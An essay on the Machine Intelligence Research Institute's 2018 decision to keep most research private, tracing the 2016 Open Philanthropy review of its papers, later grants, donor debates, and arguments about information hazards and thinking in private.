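# Judging Alignment Research That Is Not Published: MIRI's Nondisclosure Policy and Its Funders

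## How outsiders judged MIRI's research before 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of very capable AI systems. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research results private, so donors and other researchers had to judge the work largely without reading it. They had already found MIRI's research hard to judge. In 2016 a large funder had a dozen reviewers assess five of MIRI's results, and it ended up unconvinced by the research and unsure of its own verdict.

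### What MIRI was working on

MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years its staff mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. It took its present name in 2013 and turned to technical research. This history comes from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that conducted the 2016 review and later set out to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

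MIRI worked on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. People in the field contrast it with capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, whatever the effect on safety. MIRI specialized in agent foundations, mathematical research on how an agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) ought to reason and make decisions. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that he did not expect real AI systems to be built out of formal logic. He described the method as trying to design an aligned AI in theory, assuming a computer the size of Jupiter if necessary, and looking for the obstacles that remain even with that much computing power.

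Logical induction, one of MIRI's published results, is a way to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI worked it out in 2016. An academic reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the example of the decimal digit of pi at position 10<sup>100</sup>, which nobody knows. The definition of pi settles what the digit is, so on the traditional view the probability that it is a 7 is either zero or one, and we lack only the computing time to find out which. A sensible person would still put the chance at about one in ten. MIRI cared about this because any general AI will have to reason about questions whose answers it has no time to compute, including some about its own program.

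MIRI later adopted the word "deconfusion" for research meant to let people think about a topic without talking nonsense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher there, had already described the same aim in an email to Soares. Open Philanthropy saw excerpts of the email before its review began, and Soares later published part of it. Yudkowsky's example was the joke that people want an AI to have an off switch, but that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. He thought most progress so far consisted of steps like turning that joke into a stated open problem, in this case how to build a system that is indifferent to being switched off. He also counted the first proposed solution as progress, even though it failed.

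He went further, arguing that a technique anyone could use in a real system would probably have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think it obvious. Where MIRI's proofs looked hard, he said, MIRI was still flailing. An outsider who accepts this can no longer judge the research by its difficulty, which is one of the things academic referees are best placed to measure.

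### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy's staff had talked with MIRI informally for years but found it hard to assess. MIRI worked outside academia, and its questions often fitted no academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to evaluate the answers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous eighteen months and received five. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed four of the papers, with two advisers on each. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent roughly 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it related to safety. At the end of the process, staff and advisers met for a full day.

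The outside reviewers were to judge whether the results were new, sound and hard to get, while the advisers were to judge whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI.

| Result | Outside reviewers | Advisers' published rating as safety research |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015), software that lets a formal logic reason about its own proofs | One, strongly favourable | "Fairly typical" from one adviser, "Less promising than usual" from the other |
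| "Optimal Predictors" (2015), an unfinished draft | Two; opinions of the paper very mixed | None published |
| "Inductive Coherence" (2016), on probabilities that respect the logical relations between statements | Two, neither impressed | Between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual" |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" (2016), on learning from patterns when answers arrive late | Two, both critical | "Less promising than usual" or "No special claim to relevance" |
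| Logical induction, not yet written up | None | None published |

The paper on HOL, a logic used for computer-checked proofs, did best. Its outside reviewer called the result an important milestone and guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The two advisers were also impressed, as far as they felt qualified to judge, but this hardly changed their ratings. Both expected practical AI systems to reason by rules of thumb or from experience, in which case the obstacle the paper addresses may never come up. A logician could vouch for the quality of the logic but had no special expertise in forecasting whether it would matter to AI.

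The experts disagreed even on straightforward technical questions. For the paper on delayed answers, one reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection thought that a junior professor with the right background could replicate the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. The other thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two. The first reviewer also could not confirm the main theorem because of gaps in the proofs, but suspected that the gaps could be repaired with considerable effort.

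Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Its advisers agreed most firmly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The part of the write-up people remembered most was the advisers' comparison of the total output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

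The sample was not MIRI's most presentable work. Open Philanthropy had asked it to include more work by newer staff because it wanted to know what one more hire would add, and it avoided work that Christiano might have contributed to. It also left out a game theory paper that Soares thought was much more likely to impress academics than anything on the final list.

### MIRI's answer

Before the reviews came in, Soares wrote down a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would rate "Inductive Coherence" as "good", and an 8% chance for the paper on delayed answers. Afterwards he agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. The first gives a way to respect logic, so that two statements that exclude each other never get probabilities summing to more than one. The second gives a way to respect patterns, such as late digits of pi being as likely to be 3 as 5. The simple methods for doing these two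 things turned out to conflict. That conflict interested MIRI, and trying to get around it led to logical induction. A reviewer who considered either paper by itself was unlikely to see this.

He thought the real disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning a powerful system whose reasoning nobody understands in a principled way, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI arrives first. Both views rested on mathematical intuitions that he admitted were very hard to convey.

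MIRI had also warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, a lukewarm review would be almost no evidence of whether it had. Open Philanthropy reported the warning and said that it saw no compelling alternative way to address the question. But the warning was not entirely right. Soares had given the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a "good", and its reviewer admired it. He had also said that he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws, and one reviewer reported some. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted the missing steps. The reviews differed from Soares's predictions in both directions, so they were informative, at least about technical quality.

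### $500,000, with strong reservations

Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the award to August 2016. Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could have defended any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The top of that range would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers over two years, but the staff decided against it because of Open Philanthropy's "strong reservations" about the research.

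Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI a grant were not based on the five papers. MIRI had been describing the alignment problem publicly and in depth since 2001, when almost nobody else did. It had helped to start other careers and organisations that Open Philanthropy valued. Its staff had put a great deal of time into the review, and part of the grant was a thank-you for that. Open Philanthropy also had doubts about the verdict, because Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. It expected to renew the grant after a year, but said that support was unlikely to last beyond two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

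### Two donors read the same record

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician active in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers), first donated to MIRI at the end of 2016. He broadly shared the funder's doubts about the agenda but thought the graduate student comparison was unfair. He argued that much of the achievement in a new field lies in stating a problem precisely, after which the solution may be easy. Steinhardt replied that he and other reviewers had cared about this, and pointed to passages where they asked whether MIRI's definitions were the right ones. Cotton-Barratt accepted much of the correction. They still disagreed about whether MIRI was building useful theory and explaining it badly, or its explanations were poor because there was not much to explain.

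He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt because he knew its researchers, who had more than once failed to get an idea across to him and then succeeded over a year later. For instance, he had once thought decision theory was irrelevant to AI safety, but had come to see how it could matter. He granted that a failure to explain an idea is some evidence against it. He also thought a donation to MIRI would make more difference, because MIRI had just missed a fundraising target, while work closer to mainstream machine learning was now short of people more than money.

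Gregory Lewis drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that MIRI could hardly have hoped for a fairer hearing, because two of the people involved, Dewey and Christiano, had worked with MIRI before, one of them had spent 100 hours on it, and the outside experts knew the relevant mathematics. If all of them were missing the point, he argued, MIRI was starting to look more like a mystical tradition than a research group. He thought it was simpler to conclude that the research was not very good. Lewis wanted evidence that outsiders could check, such as papers at good venues and the esteem of other researchers.

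Soares took much of the blame for the misunderstanding. He had answered Dewey's questions about which specific failures the research would prevent, when he should have objected that MIRI did not choose its problems that way, and he realized only midway how differently Dewey had understood him. He also told Lewis that a cautious donor was right to wait for clearer successes. Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. Lewis later conceded, presumably because of the 2017 grant, and the money went to MIRI.

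### One reviewer and $3.75 million

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017. He estimated about a 10% chance that mature agent foundations research would significantly help anyone build aligned AI, after allowing for other approaches that might work instead. He gave heavy weight to the technical advisers' opinion and to how few AI researchers were excited by the work.

He considered whether outsiders were unenthusiastic about MIRI merely because it wrote strangely and stood apart from universities. He thought something like this was true of its decision theory, which he considered good philosophy though few professional philosophers had taken it up. A handful of philosophers who had studied the work seriously had persuaded him of its quality, but he knew of no comparable group who could vouch for its value to AI.

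In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual rate, and further grants followed in 2019 and 2020. The short explanation on the grant page, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, rests largely on one machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. The page doesn't name the reviewer, but describes them as someone interested in AI safety whom the machine learning community regards as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that description who was comparably excited about MIRI. Its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical on balance, but it now thought the case much more robust that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A lesser reason for the grant was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants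 in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

A philosopher of science who studies how funders choose projects found this disturbing. Open Philanthropy had published pages of reasoning and a file of reviews for its $500,000 grant, but only a few paragraphs for a grant more than seven times as large. When she wrote to ask for the criteria, Open Philanthropy answered that the decision had rested largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and that it didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. She thought that a panel should make such decisions, and that MIRI's thin record of peer-reviewed publication should count.

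Some of the replies were sound. Computer scientists publish at conferences more than in journals, and part of the logical induction paper had appeared at one. Referees are normally anonymous. But her complaint was about the missing report, and it was justified. The reviewers of 2016 were also anonymous, but anyone could read their arguments and dispute them, as Cotton-Barratt and Soares did. A donor in 2017 could read the logical induction paper but could not find out why the expert thought highly of it. Open Philanthropy also did not say how many outstanding researchers it had approached before one was enthusiastic, which made it harder to judge how much that enthusiasm proved.

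### New directions, and a secret result

Ordinary donors were also becoming more supportive. MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248 of its $750,000 target, and later gifts made up the difference. In December 2017, MIRI passed all three of its fundraising targets, the highest of which was $1.25 million.

By then MIRI was raising money for new research. During 2017 it had decided to explore new directions alongside agent foundations, with more software experiments, and it was recruiting engineers. It hoped to add about ten research staff in two years and expected its budget to rise from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. MIRI told donors the names of the first engineers but little about what they would build. It also said that the most likely way for AI to turn out well involved a project with strong security and "research closure", meaning that the project would not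 release its findings. MIRI still intended to share its own insights with leading developers.

MIRI had already tried withholding a result on a small scale. In 2016, while Open Philanthropy was commissioning outside reviews, MIRI asked it to keep logical induction confidential. Soares reprinted the list of work under review, which includes the entry "Secret result (only Paul and Daniel)". Christiano and Dewey heard the result in person and wrote reviews for their colleagues. This was an early case of insider review, in which someone with access to unpublished work reports a verdict to others. MIRI thought the result was more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain about that until it could examine a write-up. The paper came out that September, and the public version won over the anonymous reviewer of 2017.

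## November 2018: the policy and the argument that insights could be dangerous

On 22 November 2018, MIRI turned the exception it had made for logical induction into a rule. Soares announced the change in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post he wrote with several colleagues. From then on, most of MIRI's results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI called such research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would usually release a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so.

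Under this test, MIRI would keep a result private if nobody had named a specific benefit of publishing it, even if the result didn't look dangerous. An outsider who heard nothing from MIRI for a year therefore couldn't tell whether its researchers had found something alarming or nothing at all.

### What stayed public

MIRI went on publishing some of its agent foundations work. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported the policy just above an item on *Embedded Agency*, a public series by Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski. The series presents MIRI's older problems as parts of a single unsolved one, which is how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is itself a small part of the world it reasons about. MIRI also allowed exceptions to the policy, and a researcher who joined later arranged with MIRI that his work would stay public by default.

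The technical details of the new programme were to stay private for a long time, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) gives some idea of what outsiders lost. Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, had forecast the year's progress in five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest. He later scored the published results. Decision theory got a 2, against a forecast of 3. Work on how an agent can model a world larger than itself got a 1, also against a forecast of 3. Work on how an agent can trust a successor it builds got a 1, against a forecast of 2. The other two areas got a 2, as he had predicted.

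MIRI explained that more of its research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, so the scores did not measure its overall progress. It made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose. Public forecasts that are later publicly scored are one of the few ways a non-specialist can check on a research group. When an unknown share of the results is private, a low score may mean that the research went badly or that MIRI withheld good results.

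### Three themes without the details

Soares named three broad themes of the new research. The first was to find new foundations for optimization, the search for good solutions to a problem. Modern machine learning relies on gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network little by little to reduce its errors. The resulting system is hard to interpret, and MIRI wanted an alternative designed from the start to be transparent and possible to align. The second theme was to work out parts of thinking that people could understand *as* thinking, without returning to the hand-written symbolic programs of early AI. The third was to run software experiments on alignment problems deeper than any yet put into a computer environment.

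The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun the predecessor of this work about three years earlier. MIRI wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. Soares gave recruits an example of a question they might help answer: whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper limit on the amount of optimization inside an optimizer. He did not expect the new algorithms to perform practical tasks such as sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and he guessed that most people outside MIRI would consider the work to be of only academic interest.

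Soares also offered readers the rule of thumb that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new research. Donors could therefore use the public work as a guide to the private work, but those who had agreed with the sceptical reviewers of 2016 had no new reason to change their minds. Soares admitted that for the time being MIRI had to recognise its progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. The 2016 reviewers had disagreed about arguments of that kind even after being given the papers, so publication alone would not have settled whether the new research was any good.

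The themes in MIRI's announcement were too general to argue about for long. Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, which drew a dozen comments. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. He thought any model that can recognise a cat would be very complicated, and doubted that a different kind of model would avoid this. Nobody in the thread answered this reasonable technical objection to the most ambitious of the three themes.

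### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, since fewer outsiders would have a chance to collaborate with it.
- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and from people working elsewhere.
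- Fundraising would be harder, because donors would see less of the work and find it harder to know whether it deserved support.
- Keeping research private would bring social costs and extra administration.

Soares expected these costs to be substantial, and said they were the reason MIRI had not adopted the policy years before. By 2018, MIRI no longer thought that outreach was what it did best. Soares believed that most work worldwide motivated by concern about advanced AI now aimed to influence or enlarge the field, so MIRI could leave that to others and concentrate on research. Money was also less scarce, as MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018 and spent about $3.75 million. MIRI also expected the policy to speed up its research somewhat, because it believed that its researchers thought more freely in private and that their early ideas were hard to share anyway.

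MIRI planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment by meeting people in person. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists and gained one full-time employee and four interns from them. Soares wasn't very worried that the policy would slow down other researchers, because few of them seemed to get much from MIRI's work. He expected the policy's other drawbacks to have their full effect.

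Several commenters on LessWrong were more concerned than he was about the effect on others. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building a field of alignment research, although it made sense for a group that cared only about its own progress. Donald Hobson pointed out that Soares had left out future researchers. He expected that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet in the field, and that someone who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now. He suggested posting rough notes once MIRI was confident that they were safe, since dedicated readers would put up with the roughness. Another commenter, TurnTrout, planned a dissertation on AI systems that pursue their goals in a limited way, and wrote that it would be frustrating to spend it rediscovering something MIRI already knew.

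Duplication has some value. John Maxwell, another commenter, cited a NASA practice in which three teams independently build the same software and the finished system uses the majority result when the versions disagree. Alignment researchers who work separately might likewise avoid all making the same mistake. But the practice works because someone eventually compares the versions, and MIRI had set no date for such a comparison.

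Soares treated donors' difficulty in judging the work as a fundraising problem, and he was probably right that MIRI could afford to lose some donations. But donors who can inspect research can also stop funding it when it goes badly. Nondisclosure weakens that check on researchers, and MIRI's large reserves weaken it further.

### How a true idea can do harm

MIRI's other main argument was that some of its insights might be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already called this sort of danger an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

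Two of Bostrom's categories are close to what worried MIRI. An idea hazard is a risk from a general idea, even without detailed instructions. For a developer with the right background, the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be enough guidance. A development hazard comes from progress in a whole field, which can give people new powers with bad consequences whether or not they have a particular enemy. His main example is early research in quantum and particle physics, which laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. Many of the physicists who found themselves complicit in the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki had entered the profession for the joy of discovery.

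David Manheim, commenting on LessWrong, recognised MIRI's problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats because doing so could prompt bad actors to look into them. He said the issues were different in AI, but that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss "imposes a real cost". Biosecurity specialists, however, usually have a particular threat in mind and fear people who want to do harm. MIRI feared that well-meaning AI researchers would use its ideas to build powerful systems before anyone knew how to align them, and it couldn't say which ideas those would be.

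MIRI expected its research to matter mainly if it succeeded in producing an understanding of optimization clear enough to pass on to the people who build AI. MIRI argued that this understanding might help them build more powerful systems as well as safer ones, and that it is very hard to know in advance which insights will do this, because the ideas that follow from an insight may take five or ten years to appear. It concluded that it should hold its results back until it had a better idea of what they would lead to, which might take a very long time. It could later publish a result, develop it further or share it only with other safety groups that kept secrets well, but it would lose those choices if it published at once.

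### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two comparisons to explain what was uncertain. The harmless one was interval arithmetic. Computers round off most numbers, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. A program that uses interval arithmetic keeps track of a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. Given a quantity between 2 and 3, it reports that the square root is between 1.41 and 1.74, rounding outwards so that the true answer can't fall outside. This takes careful thought to get right, and its only benefit is a reliable limit on the error, since it makes nothing run faster. If alignment turns out to be like this, MIRI ought to spread its results as widely as possible so that other developers will adopt them.

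If MIRI's results turned out to be like probability theory, it was much less clear that publishing them would do good. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. It had this influence even though nobody can sort pictures of cats using probability theory alone, and an engineer can build a program that sorts them without thinking much about probability.

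Logical induction is an extension of probability theory, so the comparison was plausible. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said that MIRI had tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. According to Soares, machine learning researchers were not using it two years later. That is some reassurance, but not much if an idea's consequences can take a decade to appear. But Soares cited no case of MIRI's published research making AI more powerful. His evidence was the general history of science, in which deep insights have often had unexpected practical uses.

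The argument also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. If deep learning was already close to producing AI as capable as people, a new theory from MIRI would hardly have time to change how anyone built it. The research would then be useful mostly where it applied directly to deep learning, and there would be less reason to hide it. Soares accepted this. He said many people at MIRI thought advanced AI might come soon, but opinions there differed, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it did come soon.

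### An invented sum

Whether MIRI should publish a result can depend on a small difference in the probability of harm. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that publishing has a 50% chance of bringing a benefit worth 1 and a small chance of causing a harm worth 20. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the chance of harm is 2%, the expected harm is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, and MIRI should publish. If the chance is 5%, the expected harm is 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, and it should not. The answer changes at 2.5%. Nobody can measure the probability that an abstract idea will speed up AI years later, let alone precisely enough to tell 2% from 5%. A donor who hasn't seen the result cannot check MIRI's estimate.

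MIRI could also wait, as Soares proposed. Suppose a few years of private work would reveal for certain whether the result is harmful, but the delay would reduce the expected benefit from 0.5 to 0.4. If the chance of harm is 5%, there is a 95% chance that MIRI will find the result harmless and publish it, so waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. Publishing at once has an expected value of −0.5, and never publishing has a value of 0. If the chance of harm is 2%, waiting is still the best choice, with an expected value of about 0.39 compared with 0.1 for publishing at once.

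Waiting does so well in this example because it reveals whether the insight is harmful. If the years of private work reveal nothing, MIRI faces the same risk as before with less to gain. With a 2% chance of harm, the expected benefit and the expected harm are then both 0.4, so publishing no longer has a net expected benefit. Soares wanted to delay because it is so hard to foresee where an insight will lead. But delay only helps if a small group working in private can eventually work that out, which is a weak point in MIRI's argument. If the consequences take ten years to appear, MIRI may not learn much from a year or two of study.

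### Useless and dangerous at once

In a part of the post headed "Early deconfusion work just isn't that useful (yet)", Soares wrote that logical induction and MIRI's decision theory were of no practical use to machine learning researchers, and were not supposed to be. This seems hard to reconcile with the claim that the research might be too dangerous for them to read.

Soares thought the danger came from what people might later build on a theory, which may be very different from what they can do with it today. Probability theory, for example, once couldn't help anyone get a computer to recognise a cat. So it's consistent to say that a result has no use yet but could be dangerous later.

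If the danger comes late, a group could publish its early ideas and stop when they begin to look powerful, so MIRI didn't necessarily have to hide its work from the beginning. MIRI could reply that by then somebody else might have developed the early ideas. But probably few people would have. Soares also said that most people in the field looked at MIRI a little strangely when it got excited about such results. The outsiders most likely to study an early result closely were the few who shared MIRI's interests, and many of them, like TurnTrout, wanted to use it for alignment. Publishing a result is less dangerous, but also less useful, when fewer people would build on it.

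The argument is also most persuasive to people who already believe in the research. Somebody who expects MIRI to discover the principles of optimization has good reason to worry about who learns them. Open Philanthropy's advisers had concluded in 2016 that the agenda was unlikely to achieve much. Someone who agreed with them would expect publication to do little harm, and secrecy would deny that person the evidence that might have changed their mind. MIRI's willingness to keep its work private was a sign that it took its ideas seriously, but it was not evidence that the ideas were good.

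### What openness is good for

Bostrom, whose paper introduced the term "information hazard", was more wary of secrecy than MIRI. He wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. He warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on keeping their dealings private. He also pointed out that a clumsy attempt to hide an idea can draw attention to it.

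Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. MIRI in effect argued that its own research might not meet this condition, since a good theory of how to align an optimizer may also be a good theory of how to build one.

Bostrom and MIRI disagreed more about how openness affects AI development. Bostrom mainly feared a close race. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader can't stop for six months to add a safety mechanism without losing its lead. He was less concerned that openness might speed up AI as a whole, because he thought a little more openness would probably change the pace only modestly. MIRI worried that its work could lead to a line of capabilities research that might not otherwise exist, which could have a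 larger effect than the small changes in openness Bostrom had in mind.

Bostrom and MIRI also drew opposite lessons from the possibility that advanced AI was a long way off. Bostrom thought that early openness would then do less harm, because whatever a developer published now would have spread to everyone anyway before the final stage of the race. MIRI thought a long wait would give other people more time to turn its insights into capabilities. Both can be right, because an old idea that everyone knows gives no developer an advantage over another but may still have sped up every developer's progress.

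Soares's list of costs largely missed an argument that Bostrom had made for openness. Bostrom wrote that developers can presumably fool themselves more easily about an AI system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about what it can do. Safety research may therefore gain more than other research from the views of outsiders. Soares told recruits that they would get clear feedback at MIRI, such as whether their code passed its automatic checks or whether they had a proof. Those are good tests of whether a piece of work is correct, but not of whether it will help to align an AI, which the reviewers of 2016 had doubted.

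Bostrom generally welcomed openness about a project's values, goals and governance, which carries less risk because it needn't reveal much about the project's technology. MIRI was fairly open about its goals and reasoning. But Soares did not say who would decide whether to release a result, how many results MIRI was withholding, or whether anyone outside MIRI would review those decisions, all of which MIRI could have disclosed without revealing its insights.

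### When publication helps defence

MIRI could draw more support from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which appeared just over a year after the announcement. The paper asked when publication helps people who want to prevent misuse of a technology more than it helps those who want to misuse it. For attackers, the answer depends on whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. For defenders, the answer also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how expensive it is to put in place.

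Security researchers who find a flaw in a program normally tell its maker and later the public. Publication usually helps defenders, because the maker can often fix the flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone over the internet, and attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would not have helped defenders, because a centrifuge design is no help in building a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI was less favourable to defence than software flaws are. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. MIRI quoted their comparison with software flaws in its newsletter.

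The paper is mainly about deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends the analysis to unintended harm, which is closer to MIRI's concern. The "attackers" are then developers who are careless or who put other goals ahead of safety, and the best defence may be to fix the technology itself, before or after publication. For MIRI, that fix is a solution to alignment. Leading AI laboratories certainly had people who could use a new theory of optimization if it interested them, but it was harder to say whether they would have discovered it without MIRI. The defenders were the few alignment researchers outside MIRI, who could use its work only if they could read it.

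Shevlane and Dafoe also advised researchers to ask which publication decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than consider each decision by itself. This advice is awkward for MIRI because one small group can keep its results private and still read everybody else's. If every alignment group had done the same, none could have built on the others' work, and TurnTrout's fear of wasting a dissertation would have applied to the whole field. Shevlane and Dafoe also left out of their calculation the benefits of publishing that are unrelated to security, including better monitoring of investments in science, which MIRI's donors were about to lose.

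### The reaction in the press

*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called the policy "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to worries about publishing dangerous research. AI researchers routinely put their papers online, and Axios reported that MIRI was the first prominent research organisation to stop publishing all of its findings openly. OpenAI had written in its charter that it also expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful for somebody to try such a policy, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. But outsiders would get that data only if MIRI later told them how the research had gone.

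Three months later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but delayed releasing the larger versions because, as Shevlane and Dafoe describe, it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Other researchers knew what OpenAI was holding back and could argue about whether the danger was real. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that the delay was futile. MIRI was withholding ideas, and its critics had no comparable way to test whether the secrecy was necessary.

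## The argument that researchers think better in private

MIRI warned that its ideas might be dangerous, but it also argued that privacy would improve its research. Soares expected the policy to speed up MIRI's work significantly, even after allowing for the drawbacks. A donor who thought the ideas were harmless could still accept the policy for this reason.

Soares made three claims that people tend to mix together, though they justify different amounts of secrecy. The first is that researchers avoid whole areas of thought if they may have to share every idea. The second is that thinking about how the work looks to other people takes attention away from the work. The third is that early ideas need a lot of explaining and aren't much use until somebody has simplified them.

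### Ideas that researchers avoid having

Soares reported that many MIRI researchers, himself included, flinched away from ideas when they hadn't yet thought through whether those ideas could help someone build more powerful AI. He thought that anyone who tries to have only ideas that are fit for everybody to hear must give up all the ideas that are only *probably* safe, which might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

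Under the new policy, a researcher could have an idea, tell colleagues about it, and consider whether it was dangerous only when somebody wanted to release it. Soares said this had helped even when the worry turned out to be silly. The claim is therefore partly independent of the argument about information hazards, since people can hold back because of a danger that doesn't exist. But a researcher who was sure that MIRI's theories would never speed up AI would have no reason to hold back. A group could therefore also address the problem by persuading its members to worry less, though MIRI thought the worry was reasonable.

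This is a good argument for privacy while people are thinking, but it is much weaker once they have finished. MIRI could have kept its discussions closed and reviewed every completed result for release after a year. Researchers who expected that review might, however, censor themselves from the start. In the closed retreats and rooms that MIRI had tried, everyone knew that nothing would get out except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. If the benefit depends on that assurance, which MIRI hadn't shown, a promise to publish would remove it.

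### The attention an audience takes up

Soares wrote that people don't realise how much effort they put into imagining how their research will look to others until they spend a long time in a closed room. He said early scientific work had often come from people who were solitary or geographically isolated. Perhaps isolation let them slowly develop a new way of dividing up a subject without constantly translating it into other people's language. Many startup founders had also found that working in "stealth mode", without telling the public what they were building, greatly helped them focus.

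MIRI did not consider this gain in attention a major reason on its own, but some readers gave it more weight. Ben Pace, commenting on Bensinger's post, called the passage on focus "trivially correct" and supported it with a long quotation from the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. Grothendieck worked alone from 1945 to 1948, following his own guidelines, and said this gave him a lasting confidence in his ability that did not depend on consensus or fashion. He later met many mathematicians who seemed more gifted. Thirty years later, he thought they had done beautiful things within a framework others had set up, but had not influenced mathematics very deeply.

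But researchers can save attention without keeping secrets. MIRI also encouraged its staff to worry less about a wide audience when they did write for the public, and to treat clear exposition as a secondary priority. Writing this way frees some of the same attention and still gives outsiders papers to read, though rough ones.

### Faraday's notebooks

Soares supported the claim about early ideas with an example from the history of electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic phenomena, guided by an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a mathematical language for it, and expressed those hundreds of pages in three lines. Soares said that most of MIRI's current research was, at best, rambling in the way Faraday's journal was, and that most practical scientists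 could reasonably skip the journal and wait for the equations.

He expected a clear idea to spread easily once it existed. He wrote that at ten he had been as confused about infinity as the best mathematicians of 1700, but by twenty he was not, because he could learn the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out. MIRI would wait until its understanding had become much simpler before trying to spread it, unless a project came along that took security seriously and badly wanted this kind of research.

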